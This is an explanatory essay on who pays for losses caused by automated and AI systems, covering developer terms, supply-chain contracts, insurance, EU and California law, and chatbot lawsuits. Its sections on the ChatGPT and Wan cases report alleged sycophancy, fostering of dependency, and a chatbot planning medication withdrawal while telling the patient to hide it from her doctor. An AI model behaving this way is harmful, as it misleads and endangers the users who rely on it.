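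Patients also lose time and money to delays, and Medicare's spending doesn't include these losses. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, lives two and a half hours from the clinic that treats his back pain. When he arrived in February, he learned that he needed approval, so he had to return about a month later. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that the two trips took ten hours in all.

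#### Where the waste was

Most of the spending that WISeR targets has little to do with patients like Curry. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) found that skin substitutes accounted for 83 percent of spending on the listed services in 2024, although only 9.3 percent of the patients received them and 86 percent had treatment for bone, joint or spine pain. The average price of skin substitutes had risen from $2,300 to $21,200 in five years.

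Prior authorization can't lower prices, so CMS separately set a fixed national rate for skin substitutes from January 2026, which it expects to cut spending on them by nearly 90 percent. The price change will probably save much more than WISeR. It also places the cost on the companies that sell the products, while much of the inconvenience of WISeR falls on people waiting for pain treatment.

The pilot's future is uncertain. In June 2026 a House committee voted to stop its funding, according to The National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026), but Senate Republicans defeated a separate attempt to end it. CMS plans to add more services, and a 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possibilities. A wrongful refusal or long delay could do much more harm with these than with most services now in the pilot.

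### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Nobody has yet worked out the full cost to patients of WISeR or nH Predict. Australia's Robodebt scheme is better documented because a court and a royal commission examined it. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated system to look for benefit recipients who had under-reported their earnings, and demanded repayment.

Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the government often had only annual figures from the tax office. The system spread the annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with the person's reported income. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job, then claims benefits for the second half and correctly reports no income. The system averages her earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 over her 13 fortnights on benefits. She then has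 to prove otherwise, and may need payslips from an employer that no longer exists.

In its 2023 *Report*, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaged income. The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

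Robodebt used division and subtraction, not machine learning, and a person doing the same calculation by hand would have made the same mistake. Automation mattered because it let the government send far more demands while employing fewer people to check them. Machine learning had a larger role in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a self-learning model to select claims for inspection. Even there, much of the financial damage came from officials making parents repay a whole year's benefits over small errors.

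The people who received Robodebt demands bore its costs first. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, less than A$300 for each person who had paid.

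The government also failed to save money. The royal commission put the scheme's net cost at about A$565 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation, after new evidence about what officials had known. Taxpayers, including many of the people the government had wrongly taken money from, bore these costs.

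## How contracts and statutes divide losses

Victims of Robodebt recovered their money through a class action. People in the United States who accept ChatGPT's terms agree not to join a class action against OpenAI. Businesses that build products on a developer's model accept similar limits. Anyone who wants a developer to pay for a bad answer therefore usually starts with a contract the developer wrote, although some laws override parts of it.

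### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) make users responsible for checking ChatGPT's answers, which they rely on at their own risk. The terms exclude OpenAI's liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and cap its other liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have separate terms.

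Suppose a man pays $20 a month for ChatGPT for a year. ChatGPT tells him that his weak business plan is brilliant, and he loses $50,000 on it. Even if he could prove that OpenAI was at fault, the cap would limit his recovery to $240, less than half of 1 percent of his loss. If the wrong deadline cost the woman with the parking fine an extra $60, the cap wouldn't affect her, but she would have to show that her claim holds despite the warning that answers may be wrong, and spend hours trying to recover the $60.

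She could take the claim straight to a small claims court. Otherwise she would have to try to settle informally with OpenAI for up to 60 days before going to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims, the arbitration service hears them in batches of up to 50, each with a single set of fees. This saves some of the cost of separate cases, but each person still has to file a claim, whereas a class action can include people who never realised they had lost anything.

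Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are more favorable to users on procedure, since they send disputes to the courts of San Francisco and contain no arbitration clause or ban on class actions. They are stricter on compensation. Anthropic tries to exclude liability for direct as well as indirect losses, and it caps its liability at the greater of $100 and six months' payments, which is $120 for someone who pays $20 a month. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, found these terms still posted in October 2026.

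Users also promise to indemnify Anthropic, which means paying its costs if their use of the product, including their feedback, causes it a loss. When a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the conversation and may train on it, even if the user has opted out of training. A user can thus supply part of a training signal without pay and accept responsibility for any resulting losses. The clause is probably meant for people who submit somebody else's material, and a court might refuse to apply it more widely against a consumer.

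Few users are likely to know any of this. Birhane (2026) analyses the terms of six generative AI services from the position of a consumer in the European Union. It notes earlier evidence that people don't understand such terms well, and raises new concerns about liability and users' rights.

There is a reasonable case for some limit on liability. A company that charges $20 a month, or nothing, can't insure every decision its customers make, and unlimited liability might end free services that help many people. Warnings can also prevent harm. But *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) objects that a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" implicitly makes users responsible for checking answers, while the product sounds confident. The objection is strongest where training has rewarded that confidence. The same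 small warning appears under a correct deadline and a wrong one, so it doesn't help the woman decide which answer to check.

### What developers promise to businesses

Business customers have more bargaining power and get some concessions in return. The table compares two developers' standard terms. Its column for OpenAI's business customers describes the May 2025 version of the company's services agreement. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, OpenAI's business terms still required arbitration and capped damages at 12 months' payments in August 2026.

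| | OpenAI, consumers | Anthropic, consumers | OpenAI, businesses | Anthropic, businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages | $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is greater | $100 or 6 months' payments, whichever is greater | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration or small claims court | San Francisco courts | Arbitration | Arbitration |
| Lawsuits the developer will pay for | None | None | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
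| Lawsuits the customer must pay for | Claims over its use, if the customer is an organisation | Claims over the user's use or feedback | Claims over its applications, content or misuse | Claims over its inputs or misuse |

If a publisher sues a shop because the shop's chatbot reproduced a copyrighted paragraph, the developer will usually defend the shop and pay any damages. The shop must cover its own defense and damages if a customer sues because the chatbot gave her the wrong refund deadline. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the business responsible for judging whether outputs suit its purpose, and require it to warn its users to check facts independently. The terms' cap on damages also applies to negligence and strict product liability.

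OpenAI's copyright promise also has limits. Under the company's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, it doesn't cover test versions of products, or cases where the customer ignored a relevant safety feature, altered the output or combined it with another company's product. Google Cloud makes a similar promise, covering its training data and its models' outputs. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that vendors generally don't extend such protection to users of free versions.

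Developers could justify the copyright promise by pointing out that they chose the training data, which customers can't inspect. The same is true of the reward signal. The difference is probably that developers can estimate the cost of copyright claims more easily. The cost of an overconfident answer depends on who relies on it. The same mistake might spoil a dinner or injure a patient, and the developer may not know which businesses its customers run.

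That is a fair argument against promising to pay for every wrong answer, but it doesn't explain why a customer should pay the developer's costs. OpenAI's agreement requires a business to cover claims by outsiders that relate to the application it built on OpenAI's model. If someone harmed by the application sues OpenAI, the business may have to pay, even if OpenAI's training was at fault. Anthropic requires its business customers to cover only claims about the data they supply and about prohibited uses.

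### A loss that passes through three companies

Suppose an electronics shop buys a customer service chatbot from a software vendor, which built it on a developer's model. A manufacturer is offering a $60 rebate that buyers must claim within 30 days. The chatbot can't find the deadline in the shop's documents but confidently tells customers that they have 60 days. Two thousand of them miss the deadline and lose $120,000 in total. The shop paid the vendor $50,000 over the past year, the vendor paid the developer $30,000, and both contracts cap damages at 12 months' fees.

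| What happens | Customers lose | Shop loses | Vendor loses | Developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody complains | $120,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The shop repays everyone but can't prove a breach by the vendor | $0 | $120,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The shop repays everyone, and both suppliers pay up to their caps | $0 | $70,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |

The bottom row makes the developer's contract look more generous than it is. To recover anything, the vendor would have to show that the developer broke a promise, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises accuracy. But OpenAI promises its business customers that the service will match its documentation in all material respects, which might help the vendor if the documentation made a specific claim about how the model handles missing information.

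The developer pays for only a quarter of the harm, even in the bottom row. In the earlier model with invented numbers, a firm that paid for a quarter of the harm still gave users' approval the maximum weight in training.

### Why the shop can't inspect the training

The shop could protect itself if it knew that training had discouraged the model from admitting ignorance, but it has no practical way to find out. Both developers' business terms prohibit reverse engineering. OpenAI will give a customer an independent auditor's report once a year, but the report covers security. OpenAI also promises to notify customers of an update that materially reduces what the service can do. A change in training that made the model more agreeable might not count as such a reduction, and it might even raise the shop's satisfaction scores.

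*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what each company can see its "accountability horizon". The shop can see the vendor, and the vendor can see the developer's instructions for connecting to the model, but neither can see the raters or the guidelines they followed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that companies probably keep what they know about risks confidential for commercial reasons. It adds that some risks arise only when several companies' products interact, so no supplier knows about them in advance.

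The shop can still test the chatbot's answers. Asking about the rebate would have exposed this mistake but not its cause, and the shop would not know which of a thousand other answers had the same fault.

*Accountability in a computerized society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) identifies four barriers to holding anyone responsible for harm done by computers, all of which apply here. One is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a system that no individual seems to blame. OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, combined changes that had each looked harmless. Another is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. In its terms, OpenAI attributes inaccurate answers to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning", which is true of errors in general but doesn't explain why training made one kind of error more common.

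Another of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability is that people blame the computer itself, as Air Canada tried to do in a case about its chatbot. The last is that companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it, as both developers do in their terms. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies these barriers to machine learning and finds that the technology poses new difficulties for accountability.

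#### Blame for the person nearest the failure

If nobody can trace a failure to its source, the blame may fall on whoever last handled the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) developed this idea from accidents involving complex automated systems. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame instead of the technological system, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry.

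Contracts can create this position in advance. Under OpenAI's service terms, people who use its agents are responsible for what the agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and must supervise them. Suppose the electronics shop tells an employee to approve 200 of the chatbot's answers an hour, or one every 18 seconds. After the rebate mistake, the shop can point out that she approved the answer. The doctors who sign an insurer's refusals may be in a similar position, if the allegations about how quickly they work are true.

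Sometimes the person closest to the harm is at fault. Maitra and colleagues accept that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases invented by AI, because checking sources is part of a lawyer's job. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* sensibly proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. The lawyers could have looked up the cases, whereas the shop's employee could not have checked a deadline in 18 seconds. Neither she nor the shop could change how the developer trained the model.

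A review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, draws the gloomier conclusion that often no single party can legitimately be held accountable. This goes too far when the training signal is faulty, because the developer chose the signal, even if others failed to catch the result. It is harder to say how often the shop or its employee ends up bearing the loss because, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), there is still little research on the relationships between companies in AI supply chains.

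### Insurers withdraw

A shop that can't recover money from its suppliers may turn to its insurer. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can add them to a business's general liability policy so that it doesn't cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI.

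A general liability policy usually wouldn't cover the rebate customers' losses because they lost only money. The shop would need professional liability insurance, but the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for such policies that would remove coverage for almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusions.

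Insurers can normally spread risk because their customers don't all have accidents on the same day, but a bad update to a popular AI model could affect thousands of insured businesses at once. Armilla, a company that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling a policy for AI errors in 2025. The policy pays when a system performs worse than it did at an initial assessment, so a chatbot that was overconfident from the start might never trigger a payment.

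An exclusion gives the shop a stronger reason to test its chatbot, but affects the developer only if enough shops then demand a better model. It can also leave customers worse off, because if the shop goes bankrupt, no insurer will pay them. The exclusions for generative AI may not apply to older kinds of software, such as a tool that predicts the length of a hospital stay.

### A deployer and a vendor in court

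#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the site that said the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt applied after he flew, and the airline refused.

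Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024, saying it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

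The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also leaves open whether a contract could have protected the airline, because Air Canada mentioned its contract with passengers but didn't give the tribunal the relevant part. The chatbot's supplier was not involved in the case. Moffatt also had advantages most people in his position lack. He had kept a screenshot of the conversation, and he discovered the mistake as soon as the airline refused his application.

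#### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley had a harder task because he never saw how the software evaluated his applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says more than 100 employers rejected him after he applied through Workday, whose software helps companies manage and screen applications. He sued Workday in California in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday denies that its products discriminate and says its customers control hiring.

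American discrimination law mostly regulates employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin nevertheless allowed the main claims to continue. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated their traditional task of rejecting candidates to it. She rejected the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

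In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could choose to join. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned, so the group could be very large. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, and Workday could later ask the court to break up the group.

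Mobley therefore shows that a vendor may be liable for its software, whereas Air Canada lost its case. If a vendor shares liability, a contract that assigns all losses to the employer can settle which company pays, but it can't stop an applicant from suing the vendor. The theory is less useful against a developer whose general-purpose model runs inside the hiring software, because employers have not asked that developer to select candidates.

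### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will soon be the strongest general limit on these contracts. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

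The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, as a product. A company that supplies a component, such as a model inside someone else's chatbot, can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component caused the defect. Companies can't use a contract to limit or exclude what they owe the injured person, so a cap of $100 or 12 months' fees would have no effect on a valid claim. Companies could still agree on how to divide the cost between themselves.

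#### How the rules on evidence work

Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

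These rules could give claimants much more access to evidence about how an AI system was trained. Suppose a man in France suffers a psychiatric breakdown after a chatbot spends weeks confirming his delusions. He couldn't find out on his own how much weight the developer had given to thumbs-up ratings. With his conversations and a doctor's report, he might persuade a court to order the developer to disclose it.

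The developer could reply that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that the directive permits unless a member state has removed it. This defence would be difficult to use for sycophancy, since researchers described the risk in 2021 and Anthropic was testing for it in 2022. The developer might have more success arguing that the answers were information, which the directive's preamble distinguishes from products. Courts will have to decide when a harmful answer is evidence of defective software and when it is only information.

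#### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it wouldn't cover the parking fine, the failed business, the missed rebates or Mobley's rejections. It also wouldn't cover harm to a company, because only natural persons can claim.

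In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants in some of these cases. They would still have had to show that someone was at fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with purely financial losses still depend on each country's ordinary rules.

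### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI but doesn't give injured people a way to claim compensation. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring or for deciding who gets public benefits. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must manage risks, test the system, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, the organization using the system, must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system in decisions about them.

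The deployer must also ensure that the people who oversee the system have the competence, training, authority and support they need. Giving an employee only 18 seconds per decision would be good evidence that the deployer had failed to do so. The Act offers some protection from Elish's moral crumple zone, because it makes the deployer responsible for giving that employee a realistic chance to intervene.

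These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Europeans rejected by hiring software before December 2027 can't rely on these duties.

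Since August 2025, separate rules have required developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators that describes what the model is "designed to optimise for". The rules also require developers to give information to companies that build on the model, but the minimum list covers matters such as the model's size, inputs and training data, and doesn't include what it was optimised for. A regulator can therefore ask about the reward signal, but the vendor in the rebate example has no clear right to that information.

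Breaking the AI Act's rules can still affect who pays. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

### State laws in the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic chose California law for their standard terms with American customers. California's Civil Code has long barred contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury to others or violations of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a cap on damages for wilful injury is also invalid. A user who could prove that a developer deliberately harmed him could therefore claim more than $240. But most losses from training signals involve indifference or carelessness, which are much harder to fit into this rule.

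California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada tried that argument and lost. Other defences remain, so the shop, the vendor and the developer could each argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that one of the others was to blame. The claimant still has to show what went wrong inside a system she can't inspect. This is also a central difficulty in lawsuits claiming that a chatbot's training is a design defect.

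SB 243, which took effect on the same day, regulates companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots but may cover general assistants such as ChatGPT. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. A person injured by a violation can claim the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees.

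The fixed sum makes a case affordable even when the victim can't put a price on the harm. However, the duties concern warnings and emergencies, and a company can meet them while still training on users' approval. An earlier draft would have required operators to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

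Illinois' SB 315 adds an audit duty. An audit can show what a developer knew and when, although it doesn't compensate anyone who has suffered a loss. Its usefulness will depend on what the auditor examines. Checking that a company followed its own safety policy would reveal little about a reward signal that the policy doesn't mention.

### Who bears the loss by default

The table shows who is left with the loss if nobody takes further action, and what could move it to someone else.

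| Situation | Who bears the loss by default | What could move it |
|---|---|---|
| A user loses money after relying on a general chatbot | The user | A claim against the developer, usually limited to $100 or several months' payments. The EU's product liability rules don't cover purely financial losses |
| A customer loses money because a company's own chatbot gave her a wrong answer | The customer until she complains, then the company | A claim like Moffatt's. The company can recover little from the developer under standard terms, and its insurer may exclude AI |
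| An institution wrongly rejects an applicant with the help of a vendor's software | The applicant | A discrimination claim against the employer and, if Mobley's theory succeeds, the vendor |
| A chatbot contributes to the injury of someone who never used it | The injured person or their family | A claim against the developer, whose terms the injured person never accepted. In the EU, the new evidence rules help if the product reached the market after 9 December 2026 |

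## Lawsuits over how AI systems were trained and tested

Most lawsuits over chatbots' answers concern suicides, killings and psychiatric crises, where the losses are large enough to justify years in court. Few people will sue over a small loss, such as a $60 parking fine. The lawsuits could also reveal how a company chose its training signals, because a judge can order it to hand over internal records.

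### What a plaintiff has to prove

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so the details vary. Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove that the manufacturer sold a product, that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A design defect is a danger present in every unit because of how the company designed the product. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits when the court takes safer alternatives into account.

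The earlier model, which uses invented numbers, shows how the second test could apply to a training signal. A firm that paid for none of the harm gave users' approval the maximum weight, which produced a benefit of 100 and harm of 150. A weight of one-third would have produced a benefit of 33.3 and harm of 16.7. Because the lower weight would have reduced the benefit by 66.7 and the harm by 133.3, a court with these numbers would have good reason to call the original design defective. In a real case, the plaintiff would have to estimate similar figures from the company's records and expert testimony.

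A plaintiff who proves all this can still lose if the company is immune. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most claims over publishing material that someone else provided. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including people's right to receive it. Many plaintiffs also sue for negligence, which requires proof of carelessness but doesn't depend on whether the company sold a product.

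### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters and celebrities. Sewell Setzer began using it in 2023, when he was 14. He had romantic conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and killed himself in February 2024 shortly after his last exchange with one of them. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

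In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of Megan Garcia's claims to continue. At that stage the court had to assume that the facts she alleged were true, so it did not decide what had caused the death of her son, Sewell.

The company argued that its app was a service. The court held that it was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". It drew on an earlier Florida case in which someone hit and injured by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. That complaint didn't concern ideas in the app. Garcia's complaint was partly about what the characters had said to her son, but she also objected that the app didn't check users' ages, didn't let users report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate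 human habits such as stuttering.

The company could have fixed most of these faults without retraining its model. The human mannerisms are the closest to a training choice, but the court did not consider whether a reward signal could be a defect when it decided that the app was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defendants' point of view, describes even whether the app is a product as still open after the ruling. That is too cautious, because the court answered that question for claims about the app's design.

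The court let the company rely on its users' free speech right to receive the characters' messages, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the messages were speech. It cited a 2024 opinion in which US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett distinguished an algorithm that carries out a person's decision to exclude a message from one that automatically presents whatever it predicts a user will like.

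Her distinction could matter for sycophancy. A company that trains a model to follow its own editorial views has a fairly good claim to be expressing something. The claim is weaker if the company trains the model to give each user whatever answer that user will approve of. But users may have a right to hear an answer regardless of why the company produced it, so a court could still protect sycophantic answers.

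Garcia also had an unusual claim against Google, which had employed the founders before they started the company and rehired them later. She alleged that Google had supplied technology for the underlying model and computing services that the app couldn't have run without. The court found these allegations sufficient for her to pursue Google as the maker of a component. If other courts agree, an injured customer could sue the developer of a model inside another company's chatbot, even without a contract between them. But Google's alleged involvement was unusually close. A developer that sells standard access to its model would be harder to sue unless the plaintiff could show that the model itself was defective.

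In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties did not immediately disclose the terms, so outsiders couldn't tell what share of the families' losses the companies had agreed to pay.

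A settlement is not good evidence that the companies would have lost. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) point out in *USA Trends and Developments* that defendants may face extensive demands for records of their design decisions and internal tests, and may settle because jury awards are unpredictable. After the 2025 ruling, Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope.

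### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combined 12 lawsuits from across California as JCCP 5431. They include First County Bank's suit over the killing of Suzanne Adams and *Raine v. OpenAI*, which concerns the death of a 16-year-old boy. OpenAI supported the coordination, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank opposed it. The order dealt only with case management, and it paused the lawsuits until a new judge took over.

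Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs had asked for the coordination in November 2025. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases they described involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to foster dependency through features that included "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", a human-like manner, memory for intimate details and persistence in keeping conversations going. The Raine family alleges that ChatGPT failed to disengage, according to Mondaq.

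#### Product or service

In its filings in the coordinated cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Courts have disagreed about similar arguments over social media. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service than a product. A federal judge in the same state asked whether each disputed function was a product and declined to classify whole platforms.

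In October 2026 OpenAI made a similar argument in Florida, where it faces three federal lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Field (2026), it told the court that ChatGPT isn't a product, let alone a defective one, and that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime.

Under the reasoning in *Garcia*, OpenAI's argument is stronger against a complaint about facts than against one about sycophancy. A gunman could find the same facts in a book, and courts generally don't treat the information in books as a product. Sycophancy is harder to classify. OpenAI can say that it exists only in the words of ChatGPT's answers, so a lawsuit over it is about their content. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI chose the reward signal before any of these conversations, and that the signal affected answers on every subject.

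The plaintiffs' reply is stronger when they can show a general tendency. For example, they could give two versions of ChatGPT the same thousand false claims and count how often each agrees. A large difference would be evidence about the design, whereas a single terrible answer could come from a fault that both versions share.

The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says that OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a service would be decisive if a court accepted it. That would apply only to the strict liability claims. The families could still pursue negligence claims, for which they would have to show what OpenAI should have known and done.

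#### Whether sycophancy is a design defect

No court is known to have ruled that a company's choice of training signal was a design defect. To win on this point, the families wouldn't need to prove that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter people, because strict liability doesn't depend on the manufacturer's intentions. The product could be defective even if Lambert is right that the April 2025 update was a mistake.

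OpenAI's post-mortem on that update would help the families, because in it OpenAI partly blames a reward signal based on users' ratings. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and Adams died in August, so the families would also have to show that other versions of GPT-4o were defective. They could point out that, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version OpenAI restored was one of those Altman had called too sycophantic.

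OpenAI could argue that nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular design choice. The first National Law Review article quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know "at a specific or precise level" why a model makes the choices it does. This makes a single answer hard to explain, but it matters less for a claim about sycophancy in general, since OpenAI recognised that the April update was too sycophantic and replaced it without being able to explain each answer.

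Pointing to a safer alternative, such as the less validating GPT-5, would also help the families' case. OpenAI could answer that many users hated GPT-5's colder manner. A court would then have to decide how much people valued GPT-4o for its warmth, which a safer model could have kept, and how much for its tendency to agree with them.

#### The Wan complaint

The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died at 31, are suing OpenAI. Their complaint, described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, alleges that GPT-4o gave her a plan to stop taking her seizure medication over about 25 days and told her not to mention this to a doctor. She died in February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it had discontinued the model. It had not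 answered the allegations in court when IBTimes UK reported them.

Wan's parents compare two parts of OpenAI's Model Spec in their complaint. Users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. The parents say this shows that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and could have set one on prescription advice.

The difference fits the idea that companies take more care to avoid harm they have to pay for. Copyright owners include large companies with lawyers, and OpenAI already promises to cover many copyright claims against its business customers. A patient's family has a case that is much harder to win. The invented figures below show how this could affect a company considering a firm rule on each subject.

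| | Copyright rule | Medication rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the rule prevents | $10 million | $50 million |
| Share of that harm the company would have paid | 80% | 2% |
| Company's saving | $8 million | $1 million |
| Revenue lost because the model refuses requests | $2 million | $2 million |
| Company's net gain | $6 million | −$1 million |

The company adopts the copyright rule and rejects the medication rule, although the medication rule would prevent five times as much harm. A company that paid for all the harm might reject it too, because a ban on all prescription advice would also stop ChatGPT from explaining a label or a doctor's instructions. OpenAI says over 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If the help lost under the ban was worth $60 million, the rule would do more harm than good. Copying is also easier to define than dangerous advice, which depends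 on the patient. The Model Spec is therefore weak evidence about why OpenAI ranked the two rules as it did.

A firmer rule also might not have saved Wan. The Model Spec prohibited sycophancy, yet OpenAI's training still produced a sycophantic model. The complaint would be more persuasive with a narrower limit, such as barring ChatGPT from planning how to stop an epilepsy drug without a doctor or advising a patient to hide it. This limit would leave most of ChatGPT's help with health questions intact, and OpenAI could test whether the model followed it.

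#### Proving what caused the harm

Many plaintiffs will find causation the hardest part to prove. They usually have to show that a defect more likely than not caused the injury, and statistics alone may not be enough even when a company has caused real harm. In the earlier A/B test example, a new version of a chatbot raised the expected number of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 7 to 10.5, so only one-third of the cases among its users would be due to the change. For any one of these users, the change was therefore probably not the cause, and if every plaintiff relied on statistics alone, the company would pay nothing for the extra cases.

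The same rule can also make a company pay too much. If the new version tripled the number of cases from 7 to 21, the design would probably be the cause of any given case. All 21 people could win, including 7 who would have fallen ill anyway.

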